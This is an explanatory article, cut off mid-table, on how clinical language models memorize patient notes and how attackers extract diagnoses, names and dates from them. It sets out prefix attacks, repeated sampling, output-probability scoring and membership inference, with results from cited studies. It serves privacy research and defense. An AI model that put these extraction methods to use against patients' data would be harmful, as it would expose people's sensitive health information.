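# Memorization and extraction of patient data in fine-tuned clinical language models

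## Clinical language models, patient identifiers and the kinds of leak

A clinical language model is a language model trained further on health records, mainly the free-text notes that clinicians write about patients. Hospitals and researchers use these models to predict readmissions, find drug names in notes, assign billing codes and draft summaries. Training can also make parts of the notes, such as a named patient's diagnosis, recoverable from the model. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce or reveal specific content because that content was in its training data. Extraction is the recovery of that content by querying the model or inspecting its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

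### What a clinical note contains

The patient, doctor and practice in this short note are invented.

> Visit date: 14 March 2024. Provider: Dr. Samuel Okafor. Location: Millbrook Family Practice.
> Patient: Marta Lindqvist, born 2 June 1981.
> Chief complaint: cough for three weeks.
> History of present illness: 42-year-old school bus driver, HIV-positive since 2015, stable on Biktarvy. Dry cough with night sweats.
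> Review of systems: negative for chest pain, palpitations, nausea, vomiting.
> Assessment and plan: chest X-ray, continue Biktarvy, return in two weeks.

The top lines hold identifiers, which are text that points to a person. The history is specific to Marta. The review of systems is templated text, which is standard wording that appears in many patients' notes, often because the record software inserts it.

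Real notes are longer, and each patient has many of them. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used family-medicine notes laid out much like Marta's, with about 2,645 tokens (words or pieces of words) per note and 14 notes per patient. Clinicians also copy text from one visit's note to the next, so the line about HIV could well appear in every note Marta's doctor writes after 2015.

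### How a model learns from notes

A language model processes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "Biktarvy" may split into several. A generative model, the type behind chatbots, assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

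Training adjusts the weights slightly so that the training texts become more probable. The same procedure teaches the model both ordinary medical language and facts about individual patients. A pass over Marta's note tends to raise the probability of "night sweats" after "dry cough with", a common medical phrase, and of "HIV-positive" after "42-year-old school bus driver", a fact about one woman. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats.

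Masked models such as BERT learn to predict hidden tokens in a sentence from the words on both sides. They are good at classifying text but poor at composing it, so an attacker has to supply the sentence. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used sentences that gave a patient's name and left the condition blank, then compared how well different conditions fitted. A failure to extract much from BERT is therefore weak evidence about generative models, which will continue a note for a page or more.

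Developers usually adapt a general model. In continued pretraining, they keep training it to predict the next token, now on a large body of domain text. Ronaghi and colleagues did this to Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with nine billion weights, on about a billion tokens of notes. Fine-tuning in the strict sense comes afterwards and trains the model for a specific task, such as diagnosis. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes continued pretraining as fitting the model to the distribution and sequence of the records, and fine-tuning as adapting it further to the prediction task. Many writers use "fine-tuning" more loosely. *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* (2023), for instance, includes additional pretraining on clinical notes in the term. A few hospitals instead mix their records into the original training data.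 Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained a family of models on 80 billion tokens from the records of NYU Langone Health and 627 billion from the internet.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces how many numbers a developer has to train when fine-tuning a model. The developer keeps an original weight matrix *W* fixed, trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Any patient information stored during this training is in *B* and *A*.

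### MIMIC, and the shortage of identified notes

Much of this research uses MIMIC, a family of databases built from patient records at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released data on 38,597 adults admitted to intensive care there between 2001 and 2012. They removed names, addresses and telephone numbers, and shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, preserving the intervals between them. To get the data, researchers must complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign an agreement not to try to identify anyone. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes a later release of 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, with three underscores in place of each identifier the de-identification software found.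 The software would replace Marta's name and birth date but would probably leave her age, job and diagnosis.

Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 clinical language models in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* and found that almost all those trained on clinical text had used MIMIC-III. The database is still in use, and *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports fine-tuning on its notes.

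MIMIC has a drawback for privacy research, because patient names were removed from its notes and a model cannot leak a name that was never in its training text. Lehman and colleagues got around this by inserting randomly chosen American names where the real ones had been. They explain that if they had used identified hospital notes instead, they could not have released their data for others to check. One limitation of the substitute is that only 27,906 of the 46,520 patients had a name mentioned in any note.

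Studies on identified notes are rare because checking whether an output copies a patient's record requires the record, and hospitals seldom release identified records or the models trained on them. Wornow and colleagues found that the models not released publicly included some of the best performers, which were trained on private records. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* gives the usual reason for withholding a model, which is that anyone with the weights might extract text from the non-anonymous notes used to fine-tune it. Ronaghi and colleagues' study of identifiable notes is the important exception. They trained on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 practices, under an ethics board's waiver of consent, and kept all clinical text in a secure computing environment.

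### What the law protects

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy act of 1996, information is protected health information (PHI) if it relates to a person's health, care or payment for care and identifies that person or could reasonably be used to do so. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of a phone book. A name and number listed there are not PHI, but the same name is PHI if it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. So Marta's name on Millbrook's patient list would be PHI even with no diagnosis beside it.

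De-identification means finding identifiers and removing or replacing them. Removing the eighteen kinds listed in HIPAA is one way to exempt data from its Privacy Rule. Other details can still identify a person, since a small town may have only one 42-year-old woman who drives a school bus. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) calls such details quasi-identifiers, and its examples include profession, marital status and location.

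An attacker can also supply the identity. If the prompt contains Marta's name and the model outputs "HIV-positive since 2015", the attacker can link that diagnosis to her even though the output contains no name.

### Four kinds of leak

Verbatim extraction is the simplest kind of leak. The attacker types the top of Marta's note and the model continues with her history, word for word. Researchers detect it by looking for long runs of shared tokens. Ronaghi and colleagues count a generated token as memorized if it falls in a run of at least 30 that also appears in the patient's training notes. The rule ignores content, so a passage from the review of systems counts as much as the line about HIV. In their experiment, 4.9% of the copied passages each appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients, and a passage that common reveals almost nothing about any of them.

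A model can also disclose a diagnosis in other words. "Ms. Lindqvist takes antiretroviral medication" shares no long run of words with her note but still reveals her diagnosis. Detecting this kind of leak takes judgment about meaning. Ronaghi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to do this and then checked its judgments by hand. GPT-5 did badly where symptoms were the only evidence. Reviewers reversed its judgment on 890 of the 1,084 such outputs it had marked as disclosing a diagnosis. Counts of this kind of leak therefore depend heavily on who or what judges the outputs.

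In membership inference, the attacker already has a candidate record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can reveal sensitive information, depending on how the developers chose the patients. To study the worst case, Ronaghi and colleagues included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV). Proof that a patient's notes were in that dataset would therefore show that the patient had at least one of the six.

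Attribute inference means predicting an unknown fact about a person, and it does not require memorization. Anyone who learns that Marta takes Biktarvy, a drug for HIV, can infer that she has HIV, and so can a model that never trained on her notes. Medical models are meant to make some inferences of this kind. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) want a model to suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record was in the training data.

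Memorization is harder to distinguish from generalization in real cases. The researchers tested a model trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV, without free text. Given a very low count of a certain immune cell, the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its attempts, which the researchers accepted as sound reasoning. Given a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31%, which they flagged as suspicious. But falls in middle age are a reason to consider alcohol abuse, so the output alone cannot show whether the model drew on that general pattern or on one patient's file.

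### What an attacker has and already knows

Attackers differ first in their access to the model. An attacker with only query access types prompts and reads the replies. Some services also return output probabilities, which let the attacker compare how likely "HIV-positive" and "asthmatic" are after Marta's name, even if the model would never write either. *TRAP* (2026) uses several such scores, including the probability of the exact secret and its rank among decoys such as other diagnoses. An attacker with the weights can compute these scores without limit and also examine the model's internal states. Lehman and colleagues trained a separate classifier on BERT's internal representations to predict patients' conditions, but an attacker using this method must already know the conditions of some training patients.

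Knowledge of the patient matters just as much. Ronaghi and colleagues arrange it in steps, shown here for Marta:

| What the attacker knows | In Marta's case | Who might know it |
|---|---|---|
| Public facts, with or without the name | Age, sex, marital status, children, work as a bus driver | An acquaintance, a reader of her social media |
| Name, public facts and some medications | The above and part of her drug list | A pharmacist, a relative who helps with her care |
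| Appointment details | Name, birth date, 14 March, Dr. Okafor, Millbrook | Billing staff, her household, anyone who sees a reminder email |
| Part of the note | Appointment details and the chief complaint, perhaps the history | Someone holding a leaked record |

The researchers removed from each drug list any drug that treats the diagnosis being tested. If the prompt included Biktarvy, an HIV drug, a correct answer about HIV would show only that the model had learned what the drug treats.

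### Scoring an attack

Two numbers recur in the experiments. AUROC is the probability that a test scores a random positive case, say a patient with HIV, above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value (PPV), which some papers call precision, is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition. It depends on how common the condition is. If an attack flags a fraction *s* of the patients who have it and a fraction *f* of those who do not, and a fraction *π* of all patients have it, then

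$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

A hypothetical attack that flags 90% of patients with HIV and 5% of the others would have a PPV of 94% in the group on which Ronaghi and colleagues tested HIV, where 45.5% of patients had it. Its PPV would fall to 15% across their whole training collection, where only 0.99% had HIV. A high PPV from a balanced test group therefore does not show how far an attacker could trust a single answer about a stranger.

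AUROC can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with 50 codes from each patient's record and measured an AUROC of 0.74 for sensitive infectious diseases, which about 5% of the patients had. At their chosen threshold, however, the model flagged only 23 patients, with a precision of 41%, and found fewer than 2% of the true cases.

### When a leak counts as memorization

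Beating chance does not establish that a model has memorized patient data. Lehman and colleagues gave patients' names to BERT and ranked diagnosis codes by how well they fitted each name, which yielded an AUROC of 0.61. Ranking the codes by how common they were, with no model and no names, yielded 0.93, because common diagnoses such as high blood pressure are correct for many patients.

The remedy is a comparison. A leak counts as memorization only if it exceeds what a model not trained on that patient would produce. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, put the idea into a formula for a single document *x*:

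$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* measures performance on *x*, in their case the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. The first term averages over models trained with the document and the second over models trained without it. They trained 400 small models for each of three general text collections, each model on a random quarter of the documents. An unusual news text in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice that exists in many near-identical versions scored 0.04, because the models predicted it about equally well with or without that copy in their training data.

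For clinical notes, the comparison model must be trained on none of the patient's notes. If a developer leaves out only one of Marta's, the line about HIV may still appear in her other thirteen, and the formula would give a wrongly low value for memorization.

In an invented example, a model given Marta's appointment details writes that she has HIV in 60% of attempts, while a model trained without her records does so in 1%, and the difference is due to memorization. If the prompt also mentions Biktarvy, an HIV drug, and both models write that she has HIV in 95% of attempts, the attacker has still learned her status, but leaving her records out of training would not have protected her. Differential privacy guarantees a mathematical limit on how much one patient's records can change the result of training, and so on how much two such models can differ.

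Most hospitals cannot train hundreds of large models for such a test, so researchers use substitutes. Ronaghi and colleagues used a single model and compared patients. For each diagnosis, they took 200 people from the training data and 200 from outside it, half of each group with the diagnosis, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the attack works better on people in the training data, the difference suggests memorization. This inference depends on close matching, and for HIV the two groups still differed noticeably in their mix of sexes. Because the result is an average over a group, it can show that the model memorized diagnoses but not whether a particular correct answer about Marta came from her notes.

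## Why fine-tuned models memorize clinical notes

Much of a clinical note follows patterns shared with other notes, which a model can learn without storing anything about a particular patient. The model can predict a patient's birth date only by storing it, because the date doesn't follow such a pattern.

### From prediction error to stored fact

Training reduces the loss for each token, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives "HIV-positive" a probability of 0.02% after "42-year-old school bus driver" in Marta's note. The loss there is 8.5, and it would fall to 0.7 if the probability rose to 50%.

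The model calculates *p* from a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

so a training step pushes that score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. A token that already has a probability of 95% gets a push of 0.05, while "HIV-positive" gets almost the full 1. The strongest corrections therefore come from improbable tokens, which in clinical notes include names, dates and unusual diagnoses.

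Developers often go through the data several times, and each full pass is an epoch. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Next words in Marta's note | Before training | After 1 epoch | After 3 epochs | After 3 epochs without Marta's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "negative for chest pain," | "palpitations" | 20% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| "Dry cough with" | "night sweats" | 8% | 15% | 16% | 15% |
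| "42-year-old school bus driver," | "HIV-positive" | 0.02% | 2% | 45% | 0.03% |
| "Marta Lindqvist, born" | "2 June 1981" | 0.003% | 5% | 80% | 0.003% |

Leaving out one patient's notes makes almost no difference to how well a model learns phrases that appear in thousands of other notes, but the model can learn her diagnosis and birth date only from her own. The model learns the shared phrases early. After the first epoch they offer little further reduction in loss, so more of the remaining improvement has to come from details of individual patients.

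### Why rare cases call for memorization

Even a better algorithm may not be able to learn medicine from clinical notes without also memorizing details about individual patients. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for some kinds of data, an algorithm can't avoid memorizing training examples without losing accuracy.

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of a few common types of case and a "long tail" of rare ones, many of which appear exactly once. Suppose one of a hospital's 10,000 records describes flushing and diarrhea caused by a carcinoid tumor, a rare growth that releases hormones. If about one patient in 10,000 has these symptoms for this reason, the hospital will probably see another, and a model that has memorized the record can diagnose that patient correctly. If only one in ten million does, memorizing the record is useless. An algorithm cannot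 determine from one record how common its type is. If it ignores all cases that appear only once, it will miss the types that return, so the most accurate algorithm memorizes them all, including the useless ones.

Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times\mathbb{E}[\text{single examples the model gets wrong}]$$

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a case type, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 types, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the algorithm receives 50,000 examples. About 17% of these examples are the only one of their type. A model that does not fit those single examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum of about 15%.

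The theorem covers labels, such as the diagnosis attached to a record. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to the rest of the record. In the carcinoid case, the flushing matters and the patient's job as a welder probably does not, but an algorithm with one example and no medical knowledge cannot distinguish the relevant detail from the irrelevant one. The paper proves that for some simplified tasks, including predicting the next symbol in a sequence, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy must keep a constant fraction of all the information in its training examples, and that much of what it keeps is irrelevant to the task.

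These proofs assume that the case types are independent, which is not true of language. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets. The proofs also concern what a model contains, which an attacker may be unable to extract. The need to memorize also shrinks as the dataset grows and fewer case types appear only once.

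Memorizing some details in clinical notes is much more useful than memorizing others. Developers know in advance that a surname or telephone number is almost useless for diagnosing the next patient, so a model could do without it with little loss of accuracy. But the training loss rewards predicting a telephone number as much as predicting a symptom. Rare medical histories are a harder problem, because a model may need them for accuracy even though they can identify a patient.

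### Copied notes and near-duplicates

Repetition makes memorization much more likely. The standard early measurement is in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022), which used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights trained on web text. The paper counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared in text the models generated without a prompt. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy, and single-copy sequences hardly appeared at all. This offers patients limited reassurance, because a prompt containing a patient's name and birth date could draw out text that the model would almost never produce unprompted.

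Copying text between visits creates this kind of repetition. Ronaghi and colleagues examined the memorized passages that were clinically revealing and belonged to only one patient. Of these, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes, which they took as a sign that copying amplifies memorization. A firmer conclusion would require knowing how often passages the model did not memorize recur. The other 62.5% matched only one note word for word, so a model can memorize a passage that has no exact copies. Some of these passages may have had slightly altered copies, and all of them went through training three times, once per epoch.

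Developers can remove repeated passages before training, which is called deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on a large web collection and the other on the same collection without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the second model reproduced about a twentieth as much training text as the first.

However, clinical text often changes slightly when it is copied. Marta's age changes every year, and her doctor may add a word or update a dose. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested the effect of such changes in *Mosaic Memory* (2024). They created 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each into a book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch. They then measured how well the model's loss distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen.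 With ten exact copies, the AUROC was 0.90. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a passage that appeared once. Four evenly spaced changes were enough to keep software that looks for 50-token repeats from detecting the copies.

According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with a tenth of their text changed have 60% to 80% of the effect on memorization that exact copies have. Rewording may reduce memorization even less in larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates.

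Deduplication software built for web text would also remove the wrong things from clinical notes. It would mostly find templated text, such as the review of systems, and removing that protects nobody. To protect Marta's privacy, it would have to find the slightly different versions of the line about HIV across her notes. Even then, one copy has to stay for the model to learn from it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), an early paper in favor of the method, warns that deduplication is not enough to remove sensitive data such as medical records.

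### Epochs, model size and LoRA

Each additional epoch repeats the entire dataset, so a model trained for seven epochs sees each passage seven times even if the developer has removed every duplicate. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often their smallest model reproduced a training sequence, regardless of how many copies of the sequence the dataset contained. Shilov and colleagues found that memorization also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Three epochs in one study may therefore not be comparable to three in another.

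Larger models tend to memorize more. Kandpal and colleagues found this in two models with 117 million and 345 million weights that were trained almost identically, and suggested that the larger one reproduces more because it reaches a lower training loss. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, compared two sizes of Meditron, a model adapted to medicine by continued pretraining on clinical guidelines and research papers. They gave each version the first 50 tokens of a guideline and checked whether it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest. The 7-billion-weight version did so for 10.5% of the guidelines and the 70-billion-weight version for 21.8%. The smaller version's starting model did so for 1.2%. For research abstracts, both versions were close to that starting model's rate of 0.5%. Size therefore seems to matter most for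 text that a model is already prone to memorize.

LoRA might store less of the training data than full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Das, Kolling and colleagues compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds random noise, in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025). They trained four models with one to seven billion weights for 50 epochs on simulated customer-service chats and artificial student biographies. They measured privacy mainly by the loss on names, telephone numbers and other sensitive tokens in the training data, where a higher loss means less memorization.

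Under full fine-tuning this loss fell quickly. Under LoRA it stayed about as high as under DP-SGD for most of the training, and LoRA needed roughly half the computation. LoRA protected less against memorization in longer runs, especially in the larger models, and when its matrices were wider.

Das and colleagues offer a mathematical reason: restricting an update to a small set of directions cannot increase one example's effect on the weights. But their argument does not show that the effect becomes small. LoRA matrices also have ample room for personal facts. The pair described earlier, with a width of 16, contains 131,072 numbers. A birth date in the past century is one of about 36,500 possibilities, or roughly 15 bits, so even at one bit per number the pair could in principle hold more than 8,000 birth dates. A large model may have hundreds of such pairs.

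Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on hospital records using LoRA with a rank of 64, and the models still reproduced passages and identifiers from those records. They did not run full fine-tuning on the same records, so how much LoRA reduced memorization is unknown.

### Why the best validation loss comes too late

Developers commonly guard against overtraining by setting aside some records and checking the model's loss on them after each epoch. They end training when this validation loss stops improving and keep the version with the lowest loss. Li and colleagues tested whether this method, called early stopping, also prevents memorization.

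Researchers trained Med-Llama-3, an eight-billion-parameter medical model, to list patients' diagnoses using the records of 10,000 emergency patients admitted to Yale New Haven hospitals. They used only each patient's most recent record, so text copied between visits could not have caused the memorization. After each of ten epochs, they saved the model and measured its validation loss, its diagnostic accuracy on a separate group of patients, and its memorization ratio. This ratio is the share of training records for which the model, given the opening of the record, reproduces a run of at least 30 tokens from the rest.

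The ratio had risen substantially by epoch 3 or 4. Validation loss kept falling until epoch 7, when diagnostic accuracy peaked. By then the model reproduced a passage from 7.53% of the training records. Continuing to epoch 10 raised this to 11.61% and made the diagnoses less accurate.

Validation loss can fail to reveal memorization because it is measured on other people's records. If the model stores the fact that a patient named Marta has HIV, its predictions for a stranger with chest pain need not get worse. The same epochs also teach it general medicine, which lowers the validation loss. The loss stops falling only when the harm to predictions for new patients outweighs the benefit of further general learning, and by then the model may have memorized a good deal.

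Early stopping helped in this experiment by avoiding the rise from 7.53% to 11.61%. Stopping at epoch 3 would have limited memorization further, but the model had not yet reached its best accuracy. To choose deliberately between less memorization and better accuracy, a developer has to measure memorization on the training records.

The Yale ratio is an imperfect measure of harm to patients because Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, which reproduced passages from 0.06% of the records when given 100-token prompts. The earlier model had not learned the hospital's standard wording, so some of the increase may be templated text that the fine-tuned model would have learned from other patients' records. A model fine-tuned on a different set of Yale patients would have been a better comparison.

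Ronaghi and colleagues' family-practice model shows the same gap between training and validation loss, but much earlier. After one epoch, its loss was 0.19 on the training notes and 0.41 on the notes of 566 patients it had not trained on. Validation loss was lowest at this point, but the gap suggests that the model had already learned a great deal specific to the training patients. After three epochs, the losses were 0.11 and 0.45. At those average losses, the chance of generating a given 30-token passage exactly is about 3.5% for a training note and about one in 660,000 for a new patient's note. The researchers measured leaks only after the third epoch, so their results may overstate the leakage from a model trained for only one.

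### Persistence through later fine-tuning

A hospital may continue pretraining a model on its notes and then fine-tune it on other material for a particular task. This later training could in principle overwrite what the model memorized from the notes. Li and colleagues tested this with the smaller Meditron model, using guidelines and research abstracts rather than patient notes. Before and after fine-tuning the model on medical exam questions, they listed the passages of at least 50 tokens that it reproduced from its pretraining texts. To measure the overlap, they divided the number of passages on both lists by the number on at least one.

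The overlap was 62% to 87% for guidelines and 50% to 76% for abstracts, depending on prompt length. It understates how much the model retained, because passages that appear only after fine-tuning lower the overlap. The model still reproduced 71% to 93% of the guideline passages and 59% to 78% of the abstract passages that it had reproduced before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on exam questions is unlikely to have taught the model the long guideline extracts that appeared only afterward, so the model had probably stored them already and failed to produce them in the first test. A passage may therefore still be in a model even if a hospital's test fails to extract it.

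Li and colleagues read 400 of the passages that Meditron had reproduced from guidelines, and 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website. Text repeated that often may survive later training better than a line from one patient's record. The fine-tuning method probably mattered too. Li and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and full fine-tuning might have erased more. Anyone who obtains the original weights without the added matrices has the earlier model and everything it memorized.

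## Extraction by an attacker who holds part of a note

In a prefix attack, the attacker gives a model the true beginning of a training text and checks whether the model produces the true continuation. Researchers favor this attack because software can cut thousands of notes at the same point, have the model complete each one and count the matches. The attack requires a generative model. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that fine-tuning a masked model such as BERT replaces the component that predicts words with one that outputs only task labels, so the model can no longer write a continuation.

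### From a prefix to a match

For a short item such as a name or date, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, give a precise definition. If a prefix *c* comes just before an identifier *s* of *N* tokens in the training data, the identifier is extractable when

$$s=\underset{s':\,|s'|=N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

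Here *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s′* | *c*) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to a continuation *s′* of *c*. To be extractable, the true text must be the most probable of all continuations of its length. Marta's birth date is extractable from "Patient: Marta Lindqvist, born" if the model assigns "2 June 1981" a higher probability than any other text of that length. A probability of 3% is enough if every alternative is below 3%.

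Nobody can score every candidate, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>25</sup> continuations of five tokens. Researchers approximate the search with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This can miss the most probable continuation. Suppose that after "42-year-old school bus driver," a model gives "with" a probability of 50% and "HIV" 45%. After "HIV", the token "-positive" is almost certain, while after "with" the probability spreads over dozens of conditions. "HIV-positive" is then the most probable two-token continuation, but greedy decoding picks "with" first and never reaches it.

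The alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model chooses each token at random according to its probability and the attacker collects many continuations. In the earlier invented example, "HIV-positive" had a probability of 2% after one epoch of training. The chance that it appears at least once in 32 samples is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{32}\approx 48\%$$

The model trained without Marta's notes gave the true continuation a probability of 0.03%, so the chance that it appears at least once in 32 samples is about 1%. But the attacker receives all 32 continuations with nothing to mark the true one. If eight mention asthma and one correctly mentions HIV, the attacker would sensibly guess asthma. A researcher who holds the record would still score this as a successful extraction, so counts from repeated sampling overstate what an attacker would learn.

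For longer passages, researchers usually look for at least 30 or 50 consecutive tokens that also appear in the rest of the note. The first 50 tokens of Marta's note end at about her chief complaint. The history that follows is roughly 35 tokens long.

| What the model writes next | Reveals HIV? | 30-token match? | 50-token match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her history word for word, then invented text | Yes | Yes | No |
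| "Drives a school bus, living with HIV since 2015, doing well on Biktarvy" | Yes | No | No |
| An invented history, then a standard review of systems identical to hers, with dozens of symptoms | No | Yes | Yes |

A longer threshold makes chance matches rarer, but it also favors templated text, because standard passages are often the longest a model can reproduce without an error. Looser measures catch some of the rewording in the second row. In tests of continued pretraining, Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorization when they scored overall similarity as well as runs of exactly matching text.

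### Inpatient records at Yale

Li and colleagues ran a prefix attack on models fine-tuned on the 10,000 Yale training records, which still contained their identifiers. They fine-tuned Med-Llama-3 and the general-purpose Llama-3-Instruct, both with eight billion weights, and kept the version of each with the lowest validation loss. They gave the models the first 50 to 500 tokens of each record and compared the continuations with the rest of the record. The percentages below are the share of records from which a model reproduced at least one run of the stated length.

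| Model | Run length | 50-token prompt | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, untuned | 30 | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.69% | 4.17% | 7.24% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, fine-tuned | 30 | 2.29% | 3.89% | 17.26% | 23.82% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3, untuned | 30 | 0.00% | 0.06% | 1.03% | 5.18% | 8.82% |
| Med-Llama-3, fine-tuned | 30 | 4.63% | 7.53% | 22.27% | 25.88% | 30.52% |
| Med-Llama-3, untuned | 50 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.22% | 0.99% | 2.41% |
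| Med-Llama-3, fine-tuned | 50 | 0.63% | 1.13% | 3.69% | 4.78% | 5.59% |

The 30.52% figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret, because the untuned model, which had never trained on these records, reproduced a passage from 8.82% of them when given the same prompts. Its matches must come from general knowledge or from the prompt. Hospital records are repetitive, so a medication list in the first 500 tokens may well appear again later, and a model can copy it from the prompt.

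Med-Llama-3's fine-tuned ratio exceeds its untuned ratio by 4.6 percentage points at 50 tokens, 21.2 at 200 and 21.7 at 500. Lengthening the prompt from 200 to 500 tokens therefore raises the untuned model's ratio almost as much as the fine-tuned model's. It also leaves the attacker less to learn, since the Yale records averaged about 825 tokens and someone with 500 already has more than half of a typical record.

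Short prompts give cleaner evidence of memorization. With 50-token prompts, the untuned models reproduced practically nothing, while fine-tuned Med-Llama-3 reproduced a passage from about 463 records. Only about 63 of these records yielded a matching run of 50 tokens.

Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model whose continued pretraining included MIMIC notes. With 50-token prompts from MIMIC-III, it reproduced a 30-token run in 15.32% of cases, compared with 0.10% for its base model, Llama 2. This is more than three times the Yale ratio at the same prompt length. MIMIC leaves out patients' names, so the matches could not reveal them, but they could contain a patient's history.

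Untuned models have not learned a hospital's standard wording, so a better comparison tests the trained model on patients outside its training data. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues made that comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026), using coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without prose. They trained a small model (49.5 million weights) on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV. They then had it predict tokens 401 to 500 of the records of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 other patients, varying how much of the preceding record it received.

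Accuracy rose with longer prompts for both groups. Even with 320 to 400 tokens of context, the model was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on patients it had trained on than on new patients, so almost all of its success came from the predictability of medical care. A model 160 times larger that trains on prose may memorize much more, so the gap can't be assumed to be as small at Yale. The result is still a reason to distrust any prefix score reported without a comparison group of new patients.

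Stibbe and colleagues also tried to extract a diagnosis with prefixes. They selected 300 patients with depression from the training data and 300 from outside it, and gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished each patient's record from the rest of the training data. Over 20 continuations per patient, the version with the best validation loss produced the diagnosis 16.4% of the time for training patients and 16.8% for the others. For comparable patients with no depression diagnosis, the rates were 11.0% and 12.0%, respectively. An attacker who saw "depression" in one continuation would have learned very little. The test could have missed some memorization, because the model stopped after 1,000 new tokens and many patients' first depression diagnosis may come later.

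### What the Yale outputs revealed

A ratio of matching runs leaves open whether the matched text could harm anyone. Li and colleagues therefore searched 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct for protected health information. A detection tool found candidates, and the researchers checked each one by hand against the patient's original record. They counted 3,192 instances, or about one for every three outputs:

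| Type | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and ages | 2,212 | 69% |
| Names | 901 | 28% |
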